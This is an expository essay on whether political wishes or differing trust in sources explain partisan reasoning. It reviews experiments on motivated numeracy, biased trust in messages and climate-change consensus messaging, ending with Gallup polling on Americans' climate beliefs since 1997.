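Only 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who did not, so the trial suggests that the cream made rashes worse. It can seem to work because 223, the number of users who improved, is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

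With the skin cream, people who were better with numbers were more likely to get the right answer, whatever their politics. With the handgun ban, politics mattered too, most of all among those who were best with numbers. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side than when it did not. For less numerate partisans, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, accepting the obvious answer if they like it and looking further if they don't. Those who look further find the right answer only if they can do the arithmetic.

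But someone who is confident that handgun bans reduce crime also has reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, whatever they want to be true. The experiment makes trust an unlikely explanation, but it can't separate the effect of wanting something to be true from the effect of already believing it.

The extra polarization among numerate people has also replicated poorly. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, ran a version about immigration with 746 Western Europeans. Participants' politics again affected how they read the numbers, but the most numerate were no more polarized than the rest. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, did not find clear evidence of the extra polarization either. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical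 ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans.

Ballarini and Sloman reported that they failed to replicate the effect while testing a way to reduce bias, though the Cultural Cognition Project has questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. There is good evidence that people read a table differently when its subject is political, but little evidence that being good with numbers makes this worse.

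### Changing the goal

In a 2014 survey experiment on an American energy law, Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook varied which party participants heard was supporting the law. They also varied participants' goals directly, by encouraging some of them to form an accurate opinion. People without this encouragement tended to follow their party's endorsement, while those with it relied on the endorsement much less. This suggests that people's usual goal when thinking about party politics is not simply to be accurate.

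Encouraging people to be accurate may change how hard they think as well as what they want. A party's endorsement is a quick and fairly reliable clue about a law, and a person with little interest in the subject could sensibly stop there. If asked to take more care, she will look for reasons in the law itself. She is trying to be right in both cases but puts more effort into the second. Encouragement also doesn't always work. Taber and Lodge asked their students to be even-handed, and the students still favored their own side.

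Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order of the evidence instead. Order doesn't affect the final belief of someone who follows Bayes' rule. Eight red chips and four blue ones, for example, support the mostly red bag equally well in any order. But a wish can affect how a person reads an argument only if she already has the wish when she reads it. She may dismiss an argument against a proposal if she has already learned that her party supports the proposal, but if she reads the argument first, she doesn't yet know that she would like to dismiss it.

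In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot proposals, such as a change to Colorado's voting system. For each proposal, participants read an argument for or against it and saw the names of two supporters from one party and two opponents from the other. The proposals had real supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could present either party as the supporters without lying.

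The results included the usual signs of partisan bias. Participants rated arguments about 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when the arguments matched their existing view of the proposal. An endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as an argument in favor. But the endorsement had no more influence when it came first, so participants seem to have used it as information, as the credibility account predicts.

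The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side only after reading the evidence, those arguing in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Participants saw the same kinds of evidence whether they learned their side early or late, so the larger gap suggests that having a side to defend changed how they read it. About half of the increase in the gap appeared in the opinions participants gave as they went along.

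Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than most researchers believe, and that it arises mainly when people are arguing. Their first study gives only limited support for this conclusion, because it used proposals with supporters in both parties, and few people would gain or lose standing among their friends over their views on how Colorado counts votes. If Kahan is right, identity-protective cognition should be weak on such questions and strong on gun control or climate change.

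### A message that says nothing about its source

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022) studied the more divisive issues with a design that leaves little room for prior beliefs or trust. Participants answered numerical questions. For example, they were told that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and were asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency.

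1. A participant gives her median guess, meaning that she thinks the true figure is as likely to be above it as below it. Suppose she says 56.
2. A computer randomly picks one of two sources. One always tells the truth, and the other always gives the false answer. She doesn't know which it picked.
3. The source tells her either that the true figure is greater than 56 or that it is less than 56.
4. She says how likely she thinks it is that the message came from the truthful source.

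If q is the probability she gives to the figure being above her guess, the truthful source will say "greater" with probability q and the false one with probability 1 − q. If she thinks the computer was equally likely to pick either source, then after hearing "greater" her trust in the source should be

q / (q + (1 − q)) = q

She chose her guess so that q is one half, so her trust in the source should stay at 50% whether she hears "greater" or "less". Someone who expected a rate of 40 and someone who expected 70 should react the same way, because each hears a message about their own guess. Neither has any history with the source. But if she is a Republican who wants to believe that crime rose under Obama, she may trust the source more when she hears "greater".

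Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with 987 Americans who passed basic attention checks. On nine political topics, participants gave messages that favored their party about a 62% chance of being true and messages that went against it about 53%, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. The difference was larger among strong partisans. It was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics, including climate change. A replication in 2019 gave similar results.

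On the climate question, participants guessed what percentage of scientists in a survey had said that climate change is mostly due to human activity. The correct answer was 87%. Republicans guessed 75% on average and Democrats 85%. The experiment therefore shows a motive affecting people's beliefs about scientists' opinions, which are related to but separate from their beliefs about what causes global warming.

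Participants also trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones on political topics, though not on neutral ones like the latitude of the center of the country. Thaler argues that people's wishes had already pushed their guesses too far in one direction, so a true message told them to move back and a false one told them to go further.

In Thaler's formula, a wish acts like an extra piece of evidence. A difference of 62% against 53% means the wish multiplied the odds by only about 1.2 in each direction, while a single red chip in Edwards's experiment should multiply them by 2.3. Good evidence would easily outweigh a wish of this size.

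The result depends on participants giving their true median. Exaggerating their guesses to favor their party would not produce it, because a message that the truth is even further in that direction should then seem less likely. But toning their guesses down, perhaps to avoid sounding extreme, would. If their guesses left a 54.5% chance that the truth was on their party's side, they should trust the welcome message 9 points more even without any motive. Thaler points out that if participants had moved their guesses towards what most people would say, they should also have trusted false messages more on neutral questions, and they did not. They may still have toned down only their political answers.

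Kahan would object to Thaler's use of participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He considers such samples invalid for studying this subject because they lean left and the conservatives in them may be unusual. In Thaler's sample, 64% preferred the Democrats and 27% the Republicans. Using such a sample makes the exact size of the effect in the whole country uncertain, but it doesn't explain why the effect appeared.

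### Paying for a preferred outcome

Partisans come to an experiment with both wishes and beliefs about politics, so a researcher can't assign one without the other. Qiao (*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, 2026) instead used money to make participants want a particular outcome, and used colored balls so that everyone knew the correct probabilities.

Each of 193 students saw two carts, each holding an urn marked X and an urn marked Y. A computer chose a cart and an urn at random and drew a ball from that urn. The students saw the ball's color and estimated the probability that it came from an urn marked X. In one set of rounds, they earned the same amount whichever urn the computer had chosen. In the other set, they earned about 13 cents more if it had chosen an urn marked X. In both sets, they could also win a prize for accurate estimates.

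The two carts gave conflicting interpretations of the same ball. In one version, the urns contained these shares of purple balls:

| | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% |

If the ball is purple, the probability that it came from X is 74% under cart A and 29% under cart B, where Y is more likely. Bayes' rule averages the two, giving cart B slightly more weight because it contains more purple balls, and the result is 49%. But some people use only the explanation that fits best, which here is cart B, and answer 29%.

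A wish can affect these people more, because it can make them switch explanations. Suppose the wish acts like extra evidence for X and also affects how well each cart seems to fit. The estimates for X are then:

| Wish multiplies the odds of X by | Person who averages | Person who picks the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no wish) | 49% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 38% |
| 2 | 66% | 85% |

Once the wish multiplies the odds by more than about 1.7, cart A seems to fit better, so the second person switches to it and her estimate jumps.

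Qiao used the rounds with equal pay to classify 132 students as averaging and 33 as picking the best fit. Most of the rest barely changed their estimates from the starting probabilities. The extra money raised estimates for X by 8.4 percentage points among students who picked the best fit and by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance, among those who averaged. When Qiao allowed the groups to differ in how many random errors they made, 63 students counted as picking the best fit, and the effects were 4.9 points for them and 0.1 points for those who averaged.

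This is strong evidence that a wish alone can change what people report, because the money gave no information about the urns and nobody had a reason to distrust the balls. But the method of reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the groups. In every version of the task that allowed a switch, someone who judged the fit correctly would switch only if the wish multiplied the odds by at least 1.5. A wish that strong should have shifted the averaging students' answers by around 10 points, but their answers hardly changed. Those who picked the best fit may have been more susceptible to the money. Also, 13 cents in a laboratory may not work the same way as loyalty to a party.

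### Answers given to support a party

People can give answers that favor their party without believing them, which researchers call partisan or expressive responding. This can make partisans' beliefs seem further apart than they are. In 2015, John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers and for admitting to not knowing greatly reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. Many people had apparently been giving answers they didn't believe to support their party, or guessing in its favor when they didn't know.

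Paying people for correct answers doesn't always reveal what they believe, though. A man who distrusts official statistics can earn the money by giving the official figure, because he knows the researchers will mark it correct. The gap then shrinks even though his opinion hasn't changed. Thaler notes that other people will give up money to make a political statement.

Thaler paid participants for accuracy, but not enough to discourage small distortions. Someone who overstated her trust in a message by 10 percentage points reduced her chance of winning a $10 bonus by a tenth of a percentage point on average, an expected loss of about one cent.

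Thaler has a better argument against partisan responding. Half of the participants could revise their guess after seeing the message, and they followed messages that favored their party more often than messages that did not. Someone who was only cheering for her party would have given the answer she wanted the first time and would have no reason to move further. This is fairly convincing, though someone who held back at first might treat a favorable message as permission to go further.

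### What remains after trust is held fixed

These experiments show that wishes can influence beliefs even when everyone has the same reasons to trust the evidence, so the credibility account can't explain everything. They also suggest that the influence on any single judgment is modest. Thaler found a difference of 9 points, and Qiao found an average effect of 1.7 points across all the students. The gaps are much larger in studies such as the handgun task, but prior beliefs could have contributed to those gaps.

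Even a modest bias might matter if it builds up. The wishes of Thaler's participants showed in how much they trusted a source. If a wish multiplied a person's estimate of the odds that a source was honest by 1.2 each time the source brought welcome news, ten such messages would raise that person's trust from 50% to 86%. Ten unwelcome messages, each dividing the odds by 1.2, would lower another person's trust from 50% to 14%. A later survey would show only that the two people trusted different sources, as it would with Little's newspaper reader. Thaler's experiment can't show whether this happens, because the computer picked a new source for each question. Outside the laboratory, people also sometimes find out which sources were right.

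## Climate change messages as a test of the two accounts

A skeptic reads that 97% of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet, and his opinion doesn't change. He may distrust climate scientists, or he may want to go on doubting them. To find out which, a researcher has to change something that should matter to one kind of skeptic and not to the other:

| What the researcher changes | A skeptic who distrusts climate scientists | A skeptic who wants to stay a skeptic |
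|---|---|---|
| Someone he trusts delivers the message | Moves towards it | Finds fault with the new messenger |
| The message comes with a remedy he likes | Stays where he is | Moves towards it |
| He gains a new reason to want the claim to be false | Stays where he is | Doubts it more |

Most climate studies vary none of these things. They ask people what they believe, or show everyone the same message, and then compare Republicans with Democrats. This is why Druckman and McGrath could reinterpret much of the climate literature as evidence about trust.

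### Why the best informed disagree most

If people doubted climate change because they didn't understand science, those who understood it better should worry more. In 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues reported a test of this idea. They asked 1,540 American adults questions on science and arithmetic and had them rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. On average, people who scored higher on the questions were very slightly less worried. Concern rose a little with the score among people with egalitarian and communal values but fell among people who favored hierarchy and free enterprise, so the two groups were furthest apart among the highest scorers.

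Kahan and colleagues interpreted this as identity-protective cognition, in which skilled people use their skill to reach their group's conclusion. But differences in trust would produce the same pattern. Suppose two people start at even odds on whether humans are causing warming, and they trust different newspapers, one of which reports evidence for it and the other evidence against it. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of its conclusion for a reader who trusts the newspaper. After one report each, the two readers put the probability of human-caused warming at 60% and 40%, and after ten, at 98% and 2%. People who follow science closely have read more reports, so they should disagree more even if none of them cares what the answer is.

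The 2012 study also couldn't show that thinking harder caused anything, because people who score well on science tests differ from others in many ways. In 2023, Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook measured people's beliefs about the climate, then varied how much they could think while judging arguments for and against human-caused warming. Some participants had to judge the arguments under time pressure while holding something else in memory. The judgments of those who could think freely matched their earlier beliefs more closely. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, more thought did not increase the effect of party.

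This counts against the idea that partisans use careful reasoning to defend their side. It leaves open whether party loyalty had shaped the earlier beliefs, or whether it affects the quick first reaction that both groups had time for.

### What skeptics choose to read

Skeptics also see less climate news. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, a review by Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026), describes a 2014 study by Lauren Feldman and colleagues. People who were more certain that climate change was real used conservative television and radio less and mainstream broadcast news more. Feldman and colleagues proposed a reinforcing spiral, in which people choose media that match their views, become more certain of those views, and choose more of the same media.

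Feldman and Sol Hart later showed participants an imitation of a Google search page and recorded which headlines they clicked on and how long they read. When one article was about climate change and five were about other subjects, conservative Republicans avoided the climate article more than liberal Democrats did. When all the articles were about climate change and everyone had to open at least one, conservative Republicans still spent less time reading. Presenting climate change as a public health issue made liberal Democrats read for longer but made no difference to conservative Republicans.

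Bayes and colleagues treat these results as signs of a motive. A simpler explanation is that people don't read much about problems they think are imaginary. Someone who thinks astrology is nonsense will skip the horoscope without feeling threatened by it. To show avoidance, a researcher would need to find skeptics who expected an article to be informative and still chose not to read it.

Another study in the review offers even weaker evidence. It found that people in mostly Democratic regions of the United States are more likely to search for "climate change," and people in mostly Republican regions for "global warming," a term that skeptics prefer. The study interprets this as confirmation bias, but people may simply type the words they hear around them.

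The research on media choice doesn't favor either account, but it does explain how a skeptic can miss the best evidence for years by avoiding sources that could prove them wrong.

### Telling skeptics that scientists agree

Campaigners have spent heavily on telling the public how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The strategy depends on people accepting the scientists' view once they know it. A 2018 study by Josh Pasek suggests that many won't. Among strong Republicans, 72% recognized that scientists believed humans were causing climate change, but only 36% believed it themselves. At least another 36% therefore knew the scientists' view and did not share it.

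In a 2018 experiment, Toby Bolsen and James Druckman showed people a message about the scientific consensus on climate change, and only Republicans who knew a lot about the subject were unmoved. Bayes and colleagues suggest that knowing more made these Republicans better at arguing against the message. They may also have heard it before, like Kahan's imaginary readers Ron and Rose, since a well-informed Republican has probably seen the 97% figure many times, along with the usual criticisms of it.

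In a 2019 study by Yanni Ma and colleagues, Republicans and independents who rejected climate change said a consensus message made them feel manipulated and pressured. They could have felt pressured because they had a conclusion to protect, or equally because a source they distrusted was insisting that the argument was over.

The largest experiment on the consensus message reduces the worry that it drives skeptics away. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported testing the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw it above about 68% of those who did not. It raised their own belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw it above at most about 54% of those who did not. It had no direct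 effect on support for public action. A second version, which added that scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

Identity-protective cognition seems to predict that people on the right would resist the message, but they responded more than others did, as did people with little trust in climate scientists. This result can still fit the credibility account, because both groups started with lower estimates of scientific agreement and so could change more even if they gave the message less weight. Suppose one man thinks 90% of scientists agree and moves half of the way to 97%, a gain of 3.5 points. Another thinks 55% agree, trusts the message less and moves only a quarter of the way, but gains 10.5 points.

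The message also worked better on people who were less familiar with it, which fits the simpler explanation of Bolsen and Druckman's result. The participants were volunteers recruited online, so the exact figures may not hold for whole populations.

Someone can accept that scientists agree and still doubt that they are right. This would explain why the message changed people's estimates of agreement several times as much as it changed their own beliefs. But someone protecting a conclusion could respond the same way, by changing his mind about the question that matters less to him.

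An even larger experiment tested 11 climate messages and exercises, including the consensus message, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues reported in 2024 that the most effective one for belief, which made climate change feel closer to people's own lives, strengthened it by 2.3%. With effects this small, a single message is unlikely to turn skeptics into believers, whichever account is correct.

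### Opposite reactions to the same message

John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky looked for people who move away from the consensus message and tried to explain the shift without assuming a motive. For *Rational Irrationality* (2016), they gave Australians and Americans consensus information and measured their support for free markets, trust in climate scientists and belief in human-caused warming. Australian supporters of free markets moved further towards the scientists' view than opponents did, but strong supporters in the United States moved away from it.

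Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a Bayesian network to the answers. This is a diagram of which beliefs depend on which others, with a probability attached to each link. In their network, support for free markets influenced both a person's belief about warming and their trust in scientists, and these two determined how they interpreted the consensus. The model reproduced the American result if a small number of conservatives actively distrusted climate scientists, expecting them to mislead and not just make mistakes.

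Some invented figures show how this works. A woman thinks there is a 20% chance that humans are the main cause of warming. If scientists are honest, she expects them to announce near-total agreement 90% of the time if humans are the cause and 10% of the time if they are not. If scientists are dishonest, she expects the announcement 60% of the time if humans are the cause and 90% of the time if they are not, because then they would have more to cover up. Her reaction depends on how likely she thinks they are to be honest:

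| Chance that scientists are honest | Belief in human-caused warming after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 80% | 45% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 27% | 20% |
| 10% | 16% |

With these figures, she moves away from the message whenever she thinks the chance that it is honest is less than about 27%, whatever she believed about the climate beforehand. Ordinary suspicion would not be enough, as with the farmer who heard a rival politician praise a bill.

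The model shows that distrust could produce opposite reactions, but not that it did. In the network, support for free markets lowers trust, for reasons the network doesn't specify. Someone might distrust climate scientists because commentators he trusts call them dishonest, or because their findings would justify regulations he hates. The Australian result counts against the idea that free-market values alone create a strong motive to reject the message. But American skeptics may have had an additional motive, since the issue sharply divides the American parties.

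### Eight messages to Republicans

In 2016, Jack Zhou reported an experiment in which Republicans read one of eight messages calling for more government action on climate change. Each message came from a former member of Congress, either a Republican or a Democrat, and appealed to economics, national security, moral justice or natural disasters. None of the eight increased support for government action, and three reduced it significantly.

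Bayes and colleagues attribute the three failures to readers arguing against what they read, and add that such backfire is uncommon. The eight tests shared a comparison group, so they weren't independent, and three significant falls could be more likely to occur by chance than if they had been. If that group happened to be unusually supportive, every message would seem to have backfired.

The result seems to count against the credibility account, because a Republican messenger should have been more persuasive. But Republicans may not have trusted a former congressman who disagreed with most of his party. Every message also asked for more government action, so readers could believe its claims about the climate and still oppose the policy. Druckman and McGrath made a similar point about backfire studies generally. Zhou's experiment is better evidence that Republicans dislike government programs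 than that they reject facts about the climate.

### Changing what a finding would mean

A stronger test keeps the facts and the messenger the same and changes what would follow if the facts were true. In a 2014 study, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay did this by giving participants a prediction of how much the temperature would rise this century, together with a proposed solution. When the solution was a tax on emissions or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed with the prediction. When it was a free-market solution such as new green technology, 55% did. Democrats' answers did not depend on the solution. Campbell and Kay called the Republicans' reaction "solution aversion".

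This matches the second row of the table at the start of the section, where only a skeptic with a motive should respond, and it agrees with Kahan's experiment on geoengineering. It also has the same weakness. A Republican who reads a call for a carbon tax may decide that a left-wing activist wrote the text and discount its figures too.

In 2020, Robin Bayes, Druckman and two colleagues changed people's goals directly. They encouraged different groups to be accurate, to think of themselves as loyal Republicans, or to defend their moral values. All the participants were Republicans, so differences between the parties could not explain the results. The researchers also varied the message to match different goals. For example, a message about scientific agreement suits someone who wants to be accurate, while one about what other Republicans believe suits someone who wants to fit in with them.

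The important comparison is between people who read the same message with different goals. Reminding a woman that she is a Republican shouldn't raise her trust in scientists, so if the reminder changes how she reacts to them, her goal has probably played a part. The 2026 review cites the experiment as evidence that both accuracy goals and directional goals affect opinions about climate change. It also lists the experiment among those that leave the value of consensus messages in doubt, and among those that found little backfire.

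Even this design doesn't completely separate motive from trust, because a message that many Republicans accept climate change is evidence as well as a social signal. Someone who trusts Republicans' judgment should take their opinion seriously, and reminding her of her party may bring that trust to mind. We can learn more from the experiment about whether goals matter than about how they work.

### Twenty dollars to keep

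People may also doubt climate change to excuse their own behavior, such as driving a large car or flying across the ocean. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested this with 4,000 American adults. The journal *Nature Climate Change* accepted the study plan before the researchers collected any data, so a failure to find the effect could not prevent publication.

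The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of about 800, three of which had a chance to take money from the climate. In the first comparison, the steps were:

1. One group of 800 learned of a $20 donation to fight climate change. Each person could let it go ahead, or cancel it and keep the $20.
2. A control group of 799 could only decide how to split $20 between two climate charities.
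3. Both groups then faced an unexpected question, which was how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming. Accurate answers earned money.

About 41% of the first group kept the $20. If they had needed an excuse, they could have told themselves that many scientists have doubts, which should have raised the group's average estimate. The average was instead 2.3 points lower than the control group's (33.3 compared with 35.6), a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 5.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher).

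Only people who kept the money had anything to excuse, so the size of the excuse is easier to judge among them. The upper end of the interval is a rise of 0.8 points in the whole group's average estimate. If nobody else changed their estimates, that equals an average rise of 2 points among those who kept the money. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in the control group was 13 points, so on that assumption an excuse of this kind could account for at most about a sixth of it.

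But people who gave up the $20 may have changed their answers too. They had just made a sacrifice for the climate, which gave them a reason to think it worthwhile and so to believe that few scientists have doubts. Stoetzer and Zimmermann found some sign of this in an analysis they had not originally planned. The median estimate was 5 points lower in the group that could keep the money. If each person who gave up the money had lowered their estimate by 5 points, those who kept it could have raised theirs by nearly 2, and the study would have found the same average. At the upper end of the confidence interval, they could have raised theirs by about 9. The study would then have missed a real effect because the two motives shifted estimates in opposite directions.

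Two further comparisons also found no effect. Instead of answering a question about scientists, some participants chose between a short video that followed climate science and one that disputed it. Among those who had been able to keep the $20, 49.7% chose the video that disputed the science, compared with 51.5% of those who had not been able to keep it. Other participants knew about the videos when they decided about the money, so they could count on having an excuse. They kept it 44% of the time, compared with 41% among those who didn't know, a difference well within chance. People with lower incomes, who had more reason to want the $20, were no more likely to show any of the effects.

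Participants did understand what the questions were about. In the control group, 60% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats chose the video that disputed the science. People who kept the money were also more likely to choose that video, but the random comparison is evidence against excuse-making as the reason. Someone who already doubts climate change sees less harm in canceling a donation to fight it.

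These results make it unlikely that people commonly deny the scientific consensus to excuse a single selfish act. They are weaker evidence about other excuses. *Why Are People Climate Change Deniers?* (2024), a University of Bonn press release about the study, gives the example of a frequent flyer who tells himself that the plane would have left without him. Someone who keeps $20 can similarly tell himself that $20 won't save the planet, and then he doesn't need to change his mind about scientists. Many people may not think keeping the money requires an excuse. A coal miner whose income depends on burning coal has a far stronger and more lasting motive to deny the consensus than someone keeping $20.

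The experiment does not rule out group identity as an explanation, because it varied whether people could keep the money, not their party or their friends. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that the wish to fit in with a political group may be so much stronger than the wish to excuse oneself that it hides the weaker wish's effect. They point to a difference between the parties. Democrats who could keep the money estimated 4.5 more doubting scientists than other Democrats, while Republicans who could keep it estimated 3.3 fewer than other Republicans. Neither figure was statistically significant, and the comparison was not in the original plan.

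Republicans and Democrats in the study had different beliefs about scientists. Zimmermann told the University of Bonn that the data gave some indications that denial is part of certain groups' political identity. The results don't show this, because the two groups would also have different beliefs if they merely trusted different sources.

### Wanting to belong

Bayes and colleagues define the remaining motive more precisely as social connection, the wish to keep ties with people and groups one values. In their view, it affects which climate information people look for, how they rate it and whether they change their minds. A Republican who wants to stay close to other Republicans will tend to doubt climate change, and a Democrat who wants to stay close to other Democrats will tend to accept it, even if neither has looked at the evidence.

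Their chapter contains no new experiment, and most of the work it reviews compares people who already belong to different parties. For example, in a 2013 experiment by Druckman and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats both rated the same argument about drilling for oil as stronger when it came from their own party. A person who valued her party's approval would do this, but so would a person who thought her party was usually right. The chapter ends with a call for more direct tests of which motive a situation arouses before researchers attribute the outcome to motivated reasoning. Its evidence that social connection matters is suggestive, and on most points the credibility account would predict the same thing.

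Thaler's experiment, in which a computer picked the source at random, is still the best evidence of a party motive on a climate question. He found an average difference of 9 points across political topics, which is enough to show that the motive exists but too small to explain why one person accepts human-caused warming and another calls it a hoax. Nobody has yet combined the strengths of the two designs by giving randomly chosen participants a stronger reason to fit in with their party and then measuring their trust in a source they know nothing about.

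### Trusting science but not climate science

Some skeptics do not fit either account well. They say they support science, and they know what most climate scientists think, but they still reject it. Kovaka (2019), in *Climate change denial and beliefs about science*, calls them pro-science science deniers. She thinks they have mistaken ideas about what good science looks like, and that climate science does not match those ideas.

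She has to combine separate surveys to show that some people have confidence in science but reject human-caused climate change. In one long-running survey, 88% of Americans had at least some confidence in the people who run scientific institutions. In other polls, between 32% and 52% rejected human-caused climate change. If both figures are right, at least 20% of Americans belong to both groups. However, most of the 88% had "only some" confidence. Only 40% of Americans had a great deal, and if we count only them, the two groups need not overlap at all.

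The third requirement is that skeptics know what scientists think. Kahan has argued that direct questions about scientific opinion don't measure this, because people use them to show which side they are on. He wrote a true-or-false quiz of statements beginning "Climate scientists believe that." In it, 80% of Americans correctly said that climate scientists expect global warming to flood many coastal regions, and conservative Republicans did nearly as well as liberal Democrats. Only 31% of Americans knew that climate scientists do not expect global warming to increase the risk of skin cancer. If everyone had guessed at random, 50% would have been right, so most people must have believed that scientists were more alarmed than they are.

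People can know that most climate scientists are worried without knowing how nearly unanimous they are. Stoetzer and Zimmermann's participants thought that about a third of climate scientists doubted that humans cause global warming. A person can therefore accept that skeptical scientists are outnumbered and still think that scientists are actively debating the question. Kovaka found this combination in a 2015 article in the *National Review*, a conservative magazine. The article accepted that most scientists in the field probably believe in human-caused warming, but denied that there was a consensus near 97% and said the science was far from settled.

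Kovaka describes several misconceptions that make this position easier to hold. Many people think scientists reach the truth by being personally unbiased, so they lose faith when they learn that climate scientists have political opinions or depend on grants. Most philosophers of science think objectivity comes from scientists criticizing one another's work, which doesn't require any of them to be neutral. Many people also learn at school that science means controlled experiments. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on the whole atmosphere, so climate scientists rely heavily on computer models, which critics can make sound like guesswork. Textbooks also celebrate Galileo for defying the authorities, which makes people see a lone dissenter as another Galileo.

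Liberals have the same misconceptions, so the misconceptions alone can't explain the gap between the parties. Kovaka thinks political identity makes some people want to reject climate science, and a mistaken picture of science gives them an excuse. This fits Kunda's claim that people can reach a conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it. On this view, people don't distrust most science because they have no reason to look closely at how scientists produced it. Liberals who distrust nuclear power may be using the same kind of excuse.

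The credibility account can explain most of this without assuming the wish. A man who sincerely thinks that real science uses experiments, and who hears from his usual news channel that climate science uses models, has a reason to trust it less. A liberal with the same misconception may never hear about the models, because her news channel doesn't dwell on them.

Kovaka admitted that she had no direct evidence for her hypothesis, but she made testable predictions. She expected conservatives who understand how science works to accept human-caused climate change more often than other conservatives do. She expected a smaller difference among liberals, since they already have a political reason to accept it. She also expected that understanding how science works would not push the parties further apart, although knowing scientific facts seems to do so.

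In a study published in 2021, Deena Weisberg, Asheley Landrum and colleagues tested 1,500 Americans on how science works and asked them about climate change, evolution and vaccines. People who understood science better were more likely to accept all three, whatever their politics or religion. This supports the prediction about conservatives, and it is the reverse of what Kahan and colleagues found with factual knowledge. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about science, and people who accept scientific findings may be more inclined to study how scientists reach them. An experiment that taught some skeptics why scientists use models would be more convincing. If the skeptics then accepted the models but raised a new objection, their misconception about models was only an excuse for their doubt.

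### Choosing what to say, and who should say it

Some methods of persuasion should work under either the motive or the trust account, so campaigners can use them before the dispute is settled. A conservative messenger, for example, is more credible to a conservative audience and makes it easier for them to change their minds without seeming disloyal. In 2021, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues reported a trial of this approach in two American congressional districts. For a month, Republicans there saw online advertisements about climate change that the researchers had designed for them, with speakers they were likely to respect. Republicans' acceptance that climate change is happening, is caused by humans and does harm rose by several percentage points. This result is encouraging for campaigners, though it can't show which account is right.

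The consensus message is worth using on people who haven't heard it. It corrects a real mistake, and the 27-country experiment gives little reason to fear making the right more hostile. Repeating it to a well-informed skeptic is mostly a waste of money, because he already knows the figure. An explanation of why the scientists agree, including what their models can and can't predict, would help him more. If Kovaka is right, that explanation should work best when he hears it before someone tells him that using models is a scandal.

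When people resist the evidence because of a motive, it may help to present it alongside remedies they can accept. Advertisers sometimes attach the evidence to a demand for new taxes instead, which gives some listeners a reason to hope the evidence is wrong. The results on selfish excuses suggest that campaigners need not worry as much about listeners who deny the science because they feel guilty about flying.

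Zhou's experiment varied the speaker's party, but every speaker wanted the government to do more, so it could not compare the effects of the messenger and the remedy. A trial could measure both effects in the same people by having Republican and Democratic speakers each propose either a carbon tax or a remedy that conservatives like, then asking participants about the causes of warming as well as the policy. If only the speaker mattered, distrust would be the better explanation. If a Democrat with a welcome remedy persuaded Republicans more than a Republican with a carbon tax did, that would be strong evidence that Republicans' preferences had influenced their beliefs.

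## Climate beliefs over years of warming

A single message rarely changes a climate belief by more than a few points, but Americans have lived through more than three decades of further warming since pollsters began asking them about it. If doubters were only slow to update, many of them should have changed their minds by now.

### Opinion since 1997

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun, and since 2001 whether rising temperatures are due more to human activity or to natural change. The figures up to 2016 in the table below come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and the March 2026 figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

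| | Effects have begun: Republicans | Effects have begun: Democrats | Mainly human activity: Republicans | Mainly human activity: Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | not asked | not asked |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 53% | 70% |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 40% | 72% |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 31% | 68% |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 43% | 84% |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 28% | 90% |

Each poll covers about 1,000 people, so the figure for one party can easily be off by five points. Sources also differ slightly. For 1997, *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap, 2008) gave 47% for Republicans and 46% for Democrats. By either set of figures, the parties began almost level and are now 54 points apart. Among all Americans, the share who think the effects have begun rose from 48% to 61%, but the share who blame human activity barely moved, from 61% in 2001 to 64% in 2026.

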